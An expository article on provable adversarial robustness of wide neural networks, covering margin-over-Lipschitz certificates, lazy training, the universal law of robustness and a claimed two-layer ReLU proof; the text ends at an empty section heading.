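# Provable robustness of highly over-parameterised neural networks: what the results guarantee and what they leave out

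## Robustness, width and four kinds of guarantee

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the correct answer when someone makes a small, deliberately chosen change to its input. Neural networks trained in the ordinary way mostly lack it. An attacker can alter an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a network that recognised the original misclassifies the copy, often with high confidence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) named autonomous cars, face recognition and malware detection as uses where robustness matters in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They also found that networks needed much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images.

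Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, found contradictory claims about whether large networks are more or less robust, and suspected that some of the attacks behind those claims had failed to work. A theorem avoids that problem because a proof can cover every change to the input of a given size, including those that no attack algorithm tries. Mathematicians have proved quite a few results that link robustness to the width of a network, but the results are of different kinds, and a reader who confuses them will believe much more than anyone has proved.

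### Adversarial examples and margins

An input x is a list of d numbers. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784. For a given radius r, an adversarial example for x is an input x′ = x + δ, with δ no larger than r, on which the network's answer is wrong.

Whether a perturbation δ is "no larger than r" depends on the norm used to measure it. A bound on the Euclidean norm, $\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_d^2}$, limits the total change. A bound on the maximum norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$, limits each pixel separately but lets all of them change at once. The two norms can differ by a factor of up to √d, which is 28 for a 784-pixel image. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the change has size 0.01 in the maximum norm and 0.28 in the Euclidean norm, so a radius means very little unless its norm is stated. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama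 (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, use the Euclidean norm, while Mądry and colleagues use the maximum norm. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, state their theorem for the Euclidean norm and warn of this mismatch when they compare the theorem with the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation of size at most r. Researchers cannot try every perturbation, so they run an attack algorithm on each test input and count the inputs on which the attack fails. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attack may miss a perturbation that causes an error. Gupta and colleagues list some reasons for this: a badly chosen step size, a loss function that does not suit the network, or gradients that carry no useful information about where the network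 is vulnerable.

The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. A correctly classified input whose margin exceeds r has no adversarial example within r. Computing the exact margin is infeasible for large networks, so one computes a lower bound instead.

### From steepness to a safe radius

The usual lower bound comes from the steepness of the network. Let f(x) be a single real score whose sign is the answer, positive for one class and negative for the other. The Lipschitz constant of f is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input:

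$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_{x\neq x'}\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

Suppose that f(x) is positive and that f(x′) is zero or negative. Between x and x′ the score has then fallen by at least f(x). The definition also caps the fall at Lip(f) times the distance, so

$$f(x)\le f(x)-f(x')\le \mathrm{Lip}(f)\,\|x-x'\|,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad \|x-x'\|\ge\frac{f(x)}{\mathrm{Lip}(f)}.$$

The same argument works for negative scores with the signs reversed, so the score cannot change sign within a distance of |f(x)|/Lip(f). With a score of 1 and a Lipschitz constant of 5, the safe radius is 1/5 = 0.2. If that is a Euclidean radius on a 784-pixel image, the guaranteed radius in the maximum norm is 0.2/√784 = 0.2/28, or about 0.007, which is less than two steps on a scale of 256 grey levels.

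The rule uses the ratio of the score to the Lipschitz constant, so the Lipschitz constant alone does not determine robustness. Multiplying f by ten makes it ten times as steep, but it also multiplies every score by ten, and no answer changes. Theorems about Lipschitz constants avoid this problem by fixing the labels at +1 and −1 and requiring the network to match them. An exact fit then has score ±1 at every training input and a safe radius of 1/Lip(f) around each. A small Lipschitz constant therefore guarantees a large margin, but the converse fails because a network can have a large margin at one input and still be extremely steep far from it.

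With more than two classes, the network produces one score per class, and the gap between the top two scores replaces |f(x)|. Tsuzuku and colleagues call this gap the prediction margin, although it is a difference of scores rather than a distance, so the rule is often called margin over Lipschitz. They prove that the answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of gap/(√2 · Lip(f)), where the √2 arises because an attacker can lower one score and raise another at the same time. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, gives the version for a general p-norm, which replaces √2 with $2^{1-1/p}$, or 2 for the maximum norm.

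The rule is hard to use because Lip(f) is hard to find. One method that takes little compute is to bound the steepness of each layer and multiply the bounds together, which gives a valid but usually very pessimistic result. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how pessimistic it is for a network trained without regard for smoothness. The multiplied bound was about 40 times the steepest gradient they could find anywhere. Using a global constant instead of a local one added a factor of 1.13, and another factor of 1.82 separated the local estimate from the smallest successful attack. Together these make the provable radius roughly eighty times smaller than the change that fooled the network. (These are estimates, since a search can miss the steepest gradient.) Gupta and colleagues found the same looseness when they compared networks of different sizes. The multiplied bound did not meaningfully decrease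 as the networks grew, although the sampled gradients became gentler for two of the three network families, in line with measured robustness.

### Two-layer networks, size and fit

Most of the theorems concern a network with one hidden layer:

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{m}a_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k\cdot x+b_k),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\max(t,0).$$

The width m is the number of hidden units. Each unit has a weight vector $w_k$ with d entries, a bias $b_k$ and an output weight $a_k$. It outputs zero on one side of a flat boundary in input space and rises linearly on the other. The whole function is made of flat pieces joined along folds, and its Lipschitz constant is the slope of its steepest piece. Each unit has d + 2 parameters, so the total is p = m(d + 2), or about md when d is large. A network with 784 inputs and 1,000 hidden units has 786,000 parameters. Some papers leave out the biases and others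 add a linear term to the formula, but the count stays at about md.

A network is over-parameterised if it has more parameters than it needs to fit the n training examples exactly. Fitting every label exactly, including wrong ones, is called interpolation. *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, 2020) cites results showing that about n/d units, and so about n parameters, are enough to interpolate generic data, which is roughly what one would guess from counting equations and unknowns. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, that is about 77 units, so the 1,000-unit network above has about thirteen times as many as it needs.

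The number of parameters is only a guide to whether a model can interpolate its training data. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) notes that a model with any number of parameters will fail to interpolate if its output depends on only a few of them. When a model has more freedom than it needs to interpolate, Misiakiewicz and Montanari expect the parameter settings that do so to form a surface in parameter space, so that many different functions agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. Some of these functions change slowly near the data and others change sharply, and the training algorithm determines which one is learned.

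Ordinary training has no reason to prefer the gentle ones, at least not explicitly. Adversarial training tries to supply the reason. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\ \mathrm{loss}(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

where θ collects all the weights. The inner maximum is the worst that an attacker can do to one example. To approximate it, they start at a random point near x, take a step in the direction that raises the loss, move back to the allowed region if the step has left it, and repeat. The weights then take an ordinary training step on the altered example.

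If the inner search always found the true maximum, a loss close to zero would mean that no allowed attack succeeds. But a local search may stop below the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and ended at nearly the same loss every time. This is decent evidence against a much worse example nearby, though they acknowledge that it does not rule one out. Luo accordingly classes adversarial training among the empirical defences, which lack formal guarantees. Researchers later proved that versions of adversarial training converge when the network is wide enough.

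### Lazy training and feature learning

Proofs about training are hard because the loss is a complicated function of the weights. One way out is to study networks whose weights barely move. Write θ₀ for the random weights at the start and expand the network to first order around them:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\langle\theta-\theta_0,\ \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\rangle.$$

The right-hand side is linear in θ but nonlinear in x. When this approximation stays accurate throughout training, the network is in the lazy regime. Misiakiewicz and Montanari write out the expansion for a two-layer network, where training adjusts what each unit contributes but the random initialisation fixes the region of input space where the unit is active.

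In the lazy regime one function determines how training spreads from one input to another. Suppose the network trains on an example (x′, y′) with the loss ½(f(x′) − y′)² and a small step size η. The weights move by −η(f(x′) − y′)∇f(x′; θ₀). Put that into the expansion, and the score at any other input x changes by

$$-\eta\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)\,K(x,x'),\qquad K(x,x')=\langle\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0),\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)\rangle.$$

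K measures how similar two inputs are for the untrained network. It is called the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, a name from Jacot and colleagues' *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). At finite width, K depends on the random start and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that it converges to a fixed kernel when the widths of all hidden layers go to infinity and training runs for a bounded time, a result restated in *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019). Training the network then amounts to fitting a function with a known kernel. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) stresses that this problem is convex, and mathematicians know how to solve it. They can also study how steep the solution is, which is why the NTK often appears in work on robustness.

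*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that very wide networks become lazy because of the scale of the output, not width as such. As a rough calculation, suppose the sum over m units is multiplied by 1/√m. If every unit's weights shift by a distance s, all in a helpful direction, the output changes by about m · s/√m = s√m. To change the output by 1, each unit needs to move by only 1/√m. For a network of 10,000 units that is 0.01, which is small compared with starting weights of order 1. If the factor is 1/m instead, the same shift changes the output by s, so each unit has to move by about 1 however wide the network is. More generally, the paper shows that with a factor α(m), a two-layer network with suitable random weights becomes lazy as it grows whenever m·α(m) goes to infinity. At α(m) = 1/m, the network instead approaches the mean-field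 limit, in which the units still move at infinite width.

In this second kind of training, called feature learning, the hidden units change substantially to fit the data. Chizat and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-layer ReLU network trained on labels generated by just three units. When the starting weights were small, the network's units turned towards those three. With large starting weights, the training loss still fell to almost zero, but the units moved only slightly from their random start. In a 100-dimensional version of the task, errors on new data grew with the size of the starting weights. Misiakiewicz and Montanari devote a chapter to functions that vary along a single direction, on which lazy training fails and non-lazy wide networks can do better. A theorem about "infinitely wide networks" therefore needs to specify the scaling, because networks of the same width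 can behave in opposite ways under different scalings.

### Necessity, existence, training, certificate

The claim that wide networks are provably robust could refer to any of four theorems, which differ in what they quantify over.

A necessity theorem shows that any network in a given class must have at least a certain size to fit the data robustly. The leading example is Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, which shows that, under conditions on the data and the weights, any smooth fit of noisy data needs on the order of nd parameters. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proves a version, up to a logarithmic factor, for two-layer ReLU networks with no limit on the weights. Such theorems imply nothing about networks that are large enough. Bubeck and Sellke state that their theorem concerns what a network can represent, and they suggest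 that a version for noiseless data would have to account for the dynamics of learning.

For an existence theorem one good network is enough. Bubeck and colleagues write one down. Place n data points at random on the unit sphere in high dimension, so that they lie far apart, and give each its own unit:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}10\,y_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i\cdot x-0.9).$$

At a data point $x_i$ only its own unit is active, so the score is 10 · (1 − 0.9) = 1 times the label. The function has Lipschitz constant at most 10 on the sphere, so the rule above gives a safe radius of 0.1 around each data point. This radius is again conservative, because the unit stays active until $x_i\cdot x$ drops to 0.9, at a distance of √0.2, or about 0.45. The network's weights are copied from the data, not trained, and the construction does not show whether gradient descent would find a similar network.

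Training theorems fill that gap for specific algorithms, but what they guarantee depends on which quantity they prove to be small. Chizat and colleagues, for instance, prove that a lazy, over-parameterised model approaches a perfect fit exponentially fast if its output starts near zero and its scale is large enough. This result guarantees fit but does not cover perturbed inputs. Convergence proofs for adversarial training bound the loss on perturbed inputs, but only on perturbed copies of the training examples.

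A certificate proves that one trained network's answer at one input does not change within radius r of that input. The margin-over-Lipschitz rule produces certificates from any valid upper bound on Lip(f). A network that gives the same answer to every input has a certificate for every radius at every input, so a certificate is useful only when the answer is also correct. The share of test inputs that are both certified and correctly answered is a lower bound on robust accuracy on the test set, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

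A case with one input dimension is enough to show that none of the other three theorems delivers a certificate. Let there be two training examples, x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1, and ask for robustness at radius 0.5. A single unit a·ReLU(wx + b) never takes both signs, so every network of the two-layer form that fits these labels has at least two units. That is a necessity theorem, proof included. Two units are also enough. The network

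$$g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=x$$

fits both labels and has margin 1 at both inputs, which proves existence. Now take another network of the same width:

$$h(x)=10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.9)-\tfrac{1}{1.9}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9-x).$$

The network h also fits both labels exactly, but its score crosses zero at x = 0.9, so a shift of slightly more than 0.1 from the training input x = 1 flips its answer. Width 2 is necessary, and a robust network of that width exists, but h has width 2 and is not robust.

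A training theorem that guarantees zero training error does not exclude h either, since h already has zero error and gradient descent started there would not move. A much stronger theorem might guarantee that the algorithm always ends at g, whose margins at the two training inputs are as large as any network can make them both. The training inputs would then be safe, but at the new input x = 0.05, g's score is 0.05 and the boundary is 0.05 away, so no certificate of radius 0.5 can exist there.

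## How large a network must be to fit data smoothly

About n/d hidden units are enough to fit generic data exactly, while the smooth fit that gives every data point its own unit uses n of them. Bubeck and colleagues conjectured a precise trade-off between these two sizes. Their generic data consist of n inputs spread uniformly at random over the unit sphere in d dimensions, each with a label of +1 or −1 from a fair coin flip. With high probability, they conjectured, every two-layer network of width m that fits such data exactly satisfies

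$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ C_0\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}},$$

where C₀ is a positive constant that does not depend on n, d or m. The conjecture puts no limit on the size of the weights, and it allows any Lipschitz activation (the function that each unit applies, such as ReLU). With n/d units the bound is of order √d, or 28 for 784-pixel images. With n units it is a constant. A smooth fit would therefore need about d times as many units as a bare fit. Their second conjecture is the converse: at every width between about n/d and n, some network has a Lipschitz constant of order √(n/m).

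The square root already appears with a single linear unit. If n is at most a small fraction of d, the n equations w·x_i = y_i have a solution w, and random inputs in high dimension are nearly perpendicular, so the shortest solution is close to the sum of the vectors y_i x_i. That sum has length about √n, so the slope of the function, which is the length of w, is also about √n. Bubeck and colleagues extend this to m units by splitting the data into m groups of n/m points with the same label. For each group they take the shortest w with w·x_i = 1 on the group, whose length is at most √(2n/m), and use the unit 2·ReLU(w·x − ½). This unit outputs 1 on its own group and 0 on all other training inputs.

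Each unit then has a slope of order √(n/m), as the conjecture predicts. Elsewhere on the sphere, though, several units can be active at once, and their slopes add up. For the whole network, Bubeck and colleagues proved a bound of order n·log(d)/m, which improves with width but is worse than √(n/m).

"A Law of Robustness for Two-Layers Neural Networks" proves the lower bound only in special cases, such as n ≈ d with any activation and n ≈ d^q with polynomial activations of degree q. It also proves a weaker version for all widths, which replaces the Lipschitz constant with a cruder measure of steepness computed from the spectral norm of the weight matrix. The paper's experiments trained networks on generic data and recorded the largest gradient at randomly drawn points. As d grew, this gradient stayed roughly constant in networks with n units and rose roughly in proportion to √d in networks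 with 10n/d units.

### The universal law

The conjecture allows weights of any size. Bubeck and Sellke limited their size and were able to prove a bound for almost any kind of model. Their theorem has four assumptions.

- The n training examples are independent, with labels between −1 and 1 and a label noise level σ² above zero.
- The input distribution satisfies isoperimetry with a constant c, or is a mixture of a limited number of distributions that do.
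- The model has p real parameters, which lie in a region of diameter W. Moving the parameters by a distance s changes the output by at most J·s at every input.
- The dimension d is at least a constant times cL²σ²/ε², where L is the Lipschitz constant under discussion. (Without this assumption the bound loses a factor of 1/σ.)

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, every function f in the class with

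$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\le\sigma^2-\varepsilon$$

also has

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma\sqrt{C_1c}}\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p\log(1+60WJ/\varepsilon)+\log(4/\delta)}},$$

where C₁ is an absolute constant. Up to constants and logarithms, the Lipschitz constant is at least (ε/σ)√(nd/p). A fit with a constant Lipschitz constant therefore needs on the order of nd parameters.

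Isoperimetry with constant c means that, for every bounded L-Lipschitz function f and every t ≥ 0,

$$\mathbb{P}\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\,\big]\le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{dt^2}{2cL^2}\Big).$$

The uniform distribution on the unit sphere and a Gaussian scaled to have typical length 1 both have this property, with a constant c that does not grow with d. An L-Lipschitz function of such an input typically differs from its mean by only about L/√d. These examples do not show that photographs have the property or that the noise assumption holds.

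The best possible prediction from x is the average label g(x) = E[y | x], and its expected squared error is σ². A function that reaches a training error of σ² − ε must therefore have fitted some of the random part of these particular labels, as well as the true relationship between inputs and labels. When the fit is exact, ε equals σ² and the factor ε/σ in the bound becomes σ. Coin-flip labels of +1 or −1 give σ = 1. If each label is instead a correct +1 or −1 that has been flipped with probability 10 per cent, its variance is 4 · 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.36, so σ = 0.6 and the bound is only moderately weaker.

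For a two-layer network, p is about md, so √(nd/p) becomes √(n/m), the rate in the conjecture. In a network with D layers, the constant J can grow like the Dth power of the weights, so its logarithm contributes a factor of D and the bound becomes √(nd/(Dp)). Bubeck and Sellke remove most of this dependence on depth by assuming that the product of the layers' steepness bounds is at most polynomial in the other quantities.

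The theorem applies to models with a single output score. For a model with K outputs, Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves the same rate up to a factor of at most √K, which is about 3 for ten classes. He also shows that the same rate holds without independent training examples if the inputs come from a stationary Markov chain, in which each input depends on the one before it, and there are enough of them.

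### Why a smooth function rarely fits random labels

Earlier attempts to prove the conjecture tried to measure how rich the whole set of two-layer networks is. Bubeck and Sellke instead asked how likely one fixed function is to fit the data.

Suppose the labels are coin flips and the fit has to be exact. Choose a function f with Lipschitz constant L before seeing the data. Its mean is at a distance of at least 1 from one of the two label values, say from +1. To fit an input with label +1, f must stray from its mean by at least 1, and by isoperimetry this happens with probability at most 2·exp(−d/(2cL²)). About n/2 inputs have this label, and they are independent, so f fits them all with probability at most

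$$\Big(2e^{-d/(2cL^2)}\Big)^{n/2},$$

which is exp(−nd/L²) up to constants in the exponent. With c = 1, L = 10 and d = 3,072, the chance at one input is about 4 in 10 million. With n = 50,000 the chance of fitting all of the +1 labels is below e^(−366,000).

Now take a class of N functions with Lipschitz constant at most L, again fixed in advance. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of them fits is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, or roughly

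$$N\exp\!\Big(-\frac{nd}{L^2}\Big)=\exp\!\Big(\log N-\frac{nd}{L^2}\Big).$$

This is tiny unless log N is at least of order nd/L², so a fit is unlikely unless L is at least of order √(nd/log N).

A neural network has infinitely many parameter settings, so the last step replaces them with a finite grid. From the settings whose functions are L-Lipschitz, Bubeck and Sellke choose a finite subset such that every such setting lies within ε/(8J) of a chosen one. This takes at most (1 + 60WJ/ε)^p points. By the definition of J, every L-Lipschitz function in the class is then within ε/8 of some grid function at every input, so replacing it with that grid function changes the training error by at most ε/2. If any L-Lipschitz network has training error ε below the noise level, some grid function therefore has error at least ε/2 below it. The union bound now applies with log N = p·log(1 + 60WJ/ε), which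 brings the parameter count p into the result.

An approximate fit needs one more idea. Write each label as y_i = g(x_i) + z_i, where z_i is the noise. When one expands the square in the training error, a value below σ² − ε forces

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(x_i)\,z_i\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon}{4},$$

apart from an event whose probability shrinks exponentially in nε². So f has to correlate with the noise. The constant part of f cannot do so, because the z_i nearly cancel in the average. The varying part, f(x_i) − E f, has a typical size of only L√(c/d), and its products with the noise average out to about L√(c/(nd)). For one fixed f, the chance that this average reaches ε/8 is at most 2·exp(−ε²nd/(10⁴cL²)), and the union bound takes over from there. The factor d in the law comes entirely from this step. If all one knew about f were that its values lie between −1 and 1, the exponent would be of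 order nε² and the argument would show only that a fit needs about n parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke also derive the law from a bound on generalisation. For L-Lipschitz functions with p parameters, the training loss and the expected loss on new data differ by at most about the larger of 1/√n and L√(p/(nd)), up to logarithmic factors. No function has an expected squared error below σ² on new data, so if p is much smaller than nd/L², the training error cannot be far below σ² either.

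Bubeck and Sellke show that training a large network and then compressing it to at most s nonzero parameters does not get round the law, whichever of the p parameters remain nonzero. The choice of which parameters to keep multiplies the number of possible grids by at most p^s, so s·log(p) replaces p in the bound. The large network's size therefore helps only logarithmically.

### Bump functions that reach the bound

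No argument could raise the rate √(nd/p) in general, because Bubeck and Sellke exhibit functions that attain it. With overwhelming probability, random points on a high-dimensional sphere are all at least 1 apart, as long as n is at most polynomial in d. Place a bump at each training input,

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,g\big(\|x-x_i\|\big),\qquad g(0)=1,\quad g(a)=0\ \text{ for } a\ge1,$$

with g smooth in between. Every other bump is zero at x_i, so f(x_i) = y_i. The Lipschitz constant is bounded however large n and d are. This is easiest to see with narrower bumps that fall in a straight line from 1 to 0 over a distance of ½: no two overlap, and the slope is 2 at most. To specify f one needs the d coordinates and the label of each training example, which makes n(d + 1) parameters. A smooth fit with about nd parameters therefore exists, for any labels.

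With fewer parameters, the same construction works if all inputs are first projected onto a fixed subspace of dimension p/n, so that storing the n projected inputs takes only p numbers. Projection multiplies the typical distance between two inputs by √(p/(nd)), so the bumps must be narrower by the same factor to remain separate. This makes them steeper by the inverse factor, √(nd/p), which is the rate in the law. The subspace's dimension must be at least a constant times log n, since otherwise some projected points would fall too close together. The construction therefore covers p from about n·log n up to nd.

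CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, has 50,000 training examples with 3,072 numbers each, so nd = 153.6 million. If σ and ε equal 1 and we ignore constants and logarithms, the law gives the following figures. The last column is 1/Lip(f), the largest radius that the margin-over-Lipschitz rule can guarantee around a training input.

| Parameters p | Width of a two-layer network, about p/d | Lower bound √(nd/p) on Lip(f) | Largest guaranteed radius |
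|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 16 | 55 | 0.018 |
| 1.536 million | 500 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 153.6 million | 50,000 | 1 | 1 |

Because of the square root, a network needs a hundred times as many parameters to be ten times as smooth. In the middle row, the projected bumps use about 31 of the 3,072 dimensions. This shrinks distances to a tenth, so the bumps are ten times as steep.

The constants that the table ignores are large. In the coin-flip calculation with L = 10, a class needs more than e^(366,000) functions before a fit becomes likely. If each parameter had 100 distinguishable settings, about 80,000 parameters would supply that many, roughly a twentieth of the figure in the table. The general theorem is much weaker still. Peter works out a version with explicit constants, in which the lower bound is

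$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2^9}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{cQ}},\qquad Q=p\log\!\Big(\frac{48WJ}{\varepsilon}\Big)+\log\!\Big(\frac{16}{\delta}\Big).$$

With ε = c = 1 and p = n, this comes to at most 55/512, or about 0.11. But any function that fits both a +1 and a −1 on the unit sphere has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, because its value changes by 2 over a distance of at most 2. At these sizes, the proved bound is therefore weaker than this elementary one. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, and the true ones may be far better. The law reliably describes how steepness scales with n, d and p, but its proof does not give a parameter count for a particular data set.

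### Why the weights need a limit

The number of grid points depends on W, the diameter of the region of parameter settings. For ordinary networks, W has little effect on the bound because it enters through a logarithm. If WJ/ε rises from a million to a trillion, the logarithm doubles and the bound falls by a factor of √2. If the weights are unbounded, the grid is infinite and the proof fails.

This obstacle is real, not just a weakness of the method, because a single unlimited number can hold any amount of information. A model's one parameter can be the position of a function in a long numbered list. Bubeck and Sellke build a three-layer network this way. Apart from thin slabs where some coordinate is close to zero, the signs of the d coordinates divide the sphere into 2^d cells. If n is at most 2^d/100, then with high probability at least three quarters of n random inputs are alone in their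 cells. There are 2^(2^d) ways to assign +1 or −1 to the cells, and each assignment extends to a function on the whole sphere with a Lipschitz constant of order d^(3/2). A classical theorem of Kolmogorov and Arnold expresses each of these functions as a two-layer network with a specially made activation. A third layer uses one adjustable number, a, to switch on the function at position a and switch off the others.

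For any random labels, some value of a fits at least three quarters of them. If the law held for this model with p = 1 and no limit on a, the Lipschitz constant would have to be of order √(nd). For d = 100 and n = 2^100/100, that is 2^50, or about 10^15, but the actual constant is of order 100^(3/2) = 1,000. This does not contradict the theorem, because a ranges up to 2^(2^d), and the logarithm of that number is about as large as n.

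The activation in this network is so contrived that Bubeck and Sellke cannot write it down explicitly, and they leave open whether ReLU networks allow a similar construction. The example still shows that a proof for arbitrary weights has to use something specific about the architecture. The original conjecture, which puts no limit on the weights, remained unproved for two-layer networks.

### Folds that cannot cancel

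Shmalo claims a proof for two-layer networks whose activation is continuous and piecewise linear, as ReLU is. For a ReLU network of width m with arbitrary weights, on sphere data with d ≥ 3 or on Gaussian data, a fit ε below the noise level forces

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ C_2\,\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{(m+1)\log\!\big(C_3(m+1)nd/\varepsilon\big)}}$$

with high probability, provided that n is large enough compared with 1/ε² (and, for Gaussian data, d compared with log n). This is the conjectured rate apart from one logarithm.

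His idea is to put the grid on the functions instead of the weights. Each ReLU unit folds the function along a flat boundary, or hyperplane. Very large weights can still produce a gentle function if they cancel, and Shmalo first removes the kind of cancellation that is only bookkeeping. Two units with output weights of +1,000,000 and −1,000,000 on the same hyperplane amount to nothing, so he merges all units that share a hyperplane and drops those that vanish. What remains has the form

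$$f(x)=v\cdot x+b+\sum_j\alpha_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_j\cdot x-t_j),$$

where each u_j has length 1 and no two units share a hyperplane.

After this, the Lipschitz constant of f limits the size of every coefficient. Some point on the hyperplane of unit j lies on none of the others, because two different hyperplanes meet, if at all, in a set of lower dimension, and finitely many such sets cannot cover a hyperplane. Close to this point, every other unit is either switched off or exactly linear. Along the line through the point in the direction u_j, the slope of f is some number β before the hyperplane and β + α_j after it. If f has Lipschitz constant L, both slopes lie between −L and L, so |α_j| ≤ 2L.

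Two parallel folds very close together show why near-cancellation fails. If their coefficients are +10,000 and −10,000, they cancel everywhere except in the thin strip between the two hyperplanes. The slope in that strip is about 10,000, so the Lipschitz constant is at least about that large.

On the sphere, the same argument gives |α_j|·√(1 − t_j²) ≤ 2L. The argument fails on a circle, where a fold is a pair of points and several units can fold at the same point. Shmalo gives a four-unit example on the circle in which large folds cancel.

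A gentle function thus has bounded coefficients in the merged form, whatever its original weights were. Its remaining parameters are bounded too, so a finite grid of functions is enough, and the logarithm of the grid's size is of order md·log(mnd/ε) for the relevant values of L. The rest of the proof follows Bubeck and Sellke. Since only distinct folds count, Shmalo also obtains a version in which the number of folds replaces the width. A network with a million units that fold along only a hundred hyperplanes must then satisfy the bound for a network with about a hundred units.

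For the wide end of the trade-off he gives an explicit network of width 2n. If no two training inputs on the unit sphere have an inner product above 1/8 in size, then

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n 4y_i\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i\cdot x-\tfrac34)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i\cdot x-1)\big]$$

fits all labels with a Lipschitz constant below 5. Random inputs satisfy the condition with high probability once d exceeds a constant times log n. On the sphere x_i·x never exceeds 1, so the second unit of each pair always outputs zero there, and the network is in effect the one of width n that Bubeck and colleagues had already written down, with a lower threshold. At this width the lower bound is therefore correct up to the logarithm.

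No one has shown that two-layer ReLU networks can reach √(n/m) at widths well below n. Shmalo trained some on 192 random points in 24 dimensions, with a penalty that favours less steep functions. At widths of 24, 96 and 384, the steepest slopes he found were 5.5, 4.9 and 4.8, while √(n/m) is 2.8, 1.4 and 0.7. The steepest slope fell by only about 14 per cent as the width grew sixteenfold, although he notes that the penalty is a crude proxy for the Lipschitz constant and that he did not run the training to its true minimum.

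Smooth activations are the other large gap. Two units with a smooth activation s, thresholds that differ by η, and output weights 1/η and −1/η together compute (s(u·x + η) − s(u·x))/η. As η shrinks, this approaches the derivative of s, which varies gently, while the weights go to infinity. So the bound of 2L on the coefficients has no counterpart here. For general Lipschitz activations, Shmalo proves the conjectured rate at width 1 and, under conditions on n and d, at a few other small widths, but most of the range remains open. It is also open whether the logarithm can be removed.

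Shmalo's paper is a preprint dated 7 July 2026, and he mentions no journal or peer review. He states that he used generative AI to speed up the drafting and then reviewed all the mathematics himself. Peter cites the theorem as proved, but he identifies it as a preprint, does not report having checked it, and does not use it in his own proofs. The central coefficient bound is short enough for a reader to verify by hand. The count of grid functions on the sphere is longer and more delicate, and until specialists have checked it, the two-layer law with arbitrary weights is best treated as a claimed theorem.

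### What follows for a large network

These theorems all show that a network must be large to fit its data robustly, but no size guarantees that a network that fits its data is robust. The width-2 network h from the one-dimensional example fits its data without being robust. Adding a million hidden units with output weight zero gives it far more parameters than nd, but it still computes the same function and so has the same adversarial examples.

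Padding a network with idle units is artificial, but more natural models can also have many parameters without being robust. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, which are two-layer networks with a fixed random first layer. These models stay non-robust by their measure of sensitivity, however many parameters they have, while certain NTK models become robust once p reaches the order of nd.

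The consequences of using too small a network depend on how robustness is defined. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg and colleagues (2026) prove a counterpart for classifiers, where the stability of the predicted label matters as well as the slope of the score. They again find that on the order of nd parameters are necessary for suitably regular classes of models. With fewer, a classifier that fits its training data has either a steep score or low confidence in its predictions.

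*The Cost of Robustness* (2025) covers a weaker goal, in which the network must give the right answer throughout a small ball around each training input but may be steep elsewhere. The number of parameters needed depends on the ratio of the balls' radius to the distance between differently labelled inputs. When that ratio is small, the network needs no more parameters than it would to fit the inputs alone, which for ReLU networks of unrestricted depth is about √n, up to logarithmic factors. The counting argument behind the universal law implies that networks this small must be very deep or have enormous weights. The number of parameters needed increases with the ratio. A network with far fewer than nd parameters can therefore be robust within a small radius of its training inputs, even though the law implies that it must be steep somewhere.

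## What the size law assumes about data, labels and robustness

The factor d in Bubeck and Sellke's theorem comes from assuming that the data satisfy isoperimetry, which photographs may not. The theorem also holds only for noisy labels, whereas most labels on photographs are correct. It bounds the steepest slope of a function that fits the training data, but the user of a classifier cares more about its decisions on new images. Several later theorems are meant to close these gaps.

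### Isoperimetry and effective dimension

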